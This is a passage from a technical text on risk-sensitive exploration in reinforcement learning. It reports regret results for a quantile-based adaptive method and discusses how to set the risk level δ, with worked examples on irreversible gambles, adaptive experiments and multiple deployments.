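They plotted these comparisons as curves but gave totals for a version of the grid without the shortcut, where the final regret was 297 for $c = 5$, 291 for $c = 10$ and 288 for $c = 15$. Regret thus varied little over this range and fell slightly as $c$ rose, although the bound rises with $c$. In a continuous version of the grid, with a neural network in place of the value table, the adaptive method again beat posterior sampling but took 21.2 minutes per run, compared with 5.5 for posterior sampling. The comparisons leave out methods that add an explicit bonus for rarely tried actions, so they don't show whether the quantile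 schedule explores better than those methods.

### Setting δ

If a policy will be deployed only once and the data will have no later use, the choice of $\delta$ depends only on the stakes. Suppose that reaching the target gains $G$ compared with a safe alternative and missing it loses $L$, regardless of the size of the shortfall. The risk is worth taking if the probability of missing the target is below $G/(G+L)$. A planner who sets $\delta = 0.05$ is therefore acting as if $L$ were 19 times $G$.

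If the planner will make further decisions, it also matters whether the agent can still use what it learns from a mistake. Song and colleagues' other example is a gamble that leads permanently to a good state or a bad one. The table again uses an 80% probability of the good model, with rewards per period of 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one.

| Plan | Good model (80%) | Bad model (20%) | Posterior mean | 10% level | 25% level |
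|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay safe | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Probe, then adapt | 8.1 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Irreversible gamble | 9 | −9 | 5.4 | −9 | 9 |

The agent learns which model is true whether a probe or a gamble fails. After a failed probe, it has lost 0.5 and returns to the safe reward, but after a failed gamble it has lost 14 and can no longer use what it learned. No choice of $\delta$ leads the planner to probe, since the criterion selects the safe plan at 0.1 and the gamble at 0.25. A planner can instead keep $\delta$ at 0.1 and decide how much of the guaranteed level to give up for exploration. If it requires a 10% level of at least 4.5 and then maximizes the posterior mean, it selects the probe.

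Having many deployments can favor more exploration if some happen before the rest, or more caution if they all happen at once. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) models an experimenter who tries treatments on part of a large population, stops at any point and gives one treatment to everyone else, with separate costs for the two phases. In the earlier choice between the action worth 4.5 and the uncertain one, a planner with 1,000 people to decide for might try the uncertain action on 11 of them. If its true value is 3.56, the 1% level, the trial group loses about 10 in total. If its true value is 5.3 and the trial persuades the planner to switch, the other 989 people gain about 790 in total. But if all 1,000 people receive the action at once, no one benefits from the results, and an error in the model affects everyone.

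When a planner makes separate decisions with unrelated models, $\delta$ should be smaller if a single failure would be ruinous. If a company deploys 20 policies, each with an independent 5% chance of missing its level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will miss. To keep that chance below 5%, the company needs a $\delta$ of about 0.0026 for each policy.

The schedule used for learning is unsuitable for choosing the final policy. In the adaptive method, every level approaches 1 as the rounds continue, so the agent's value estimates end up optimistic. When learning stops, the planner should solve the problem again with a $\delta$ that reflects the stakes of deployment.
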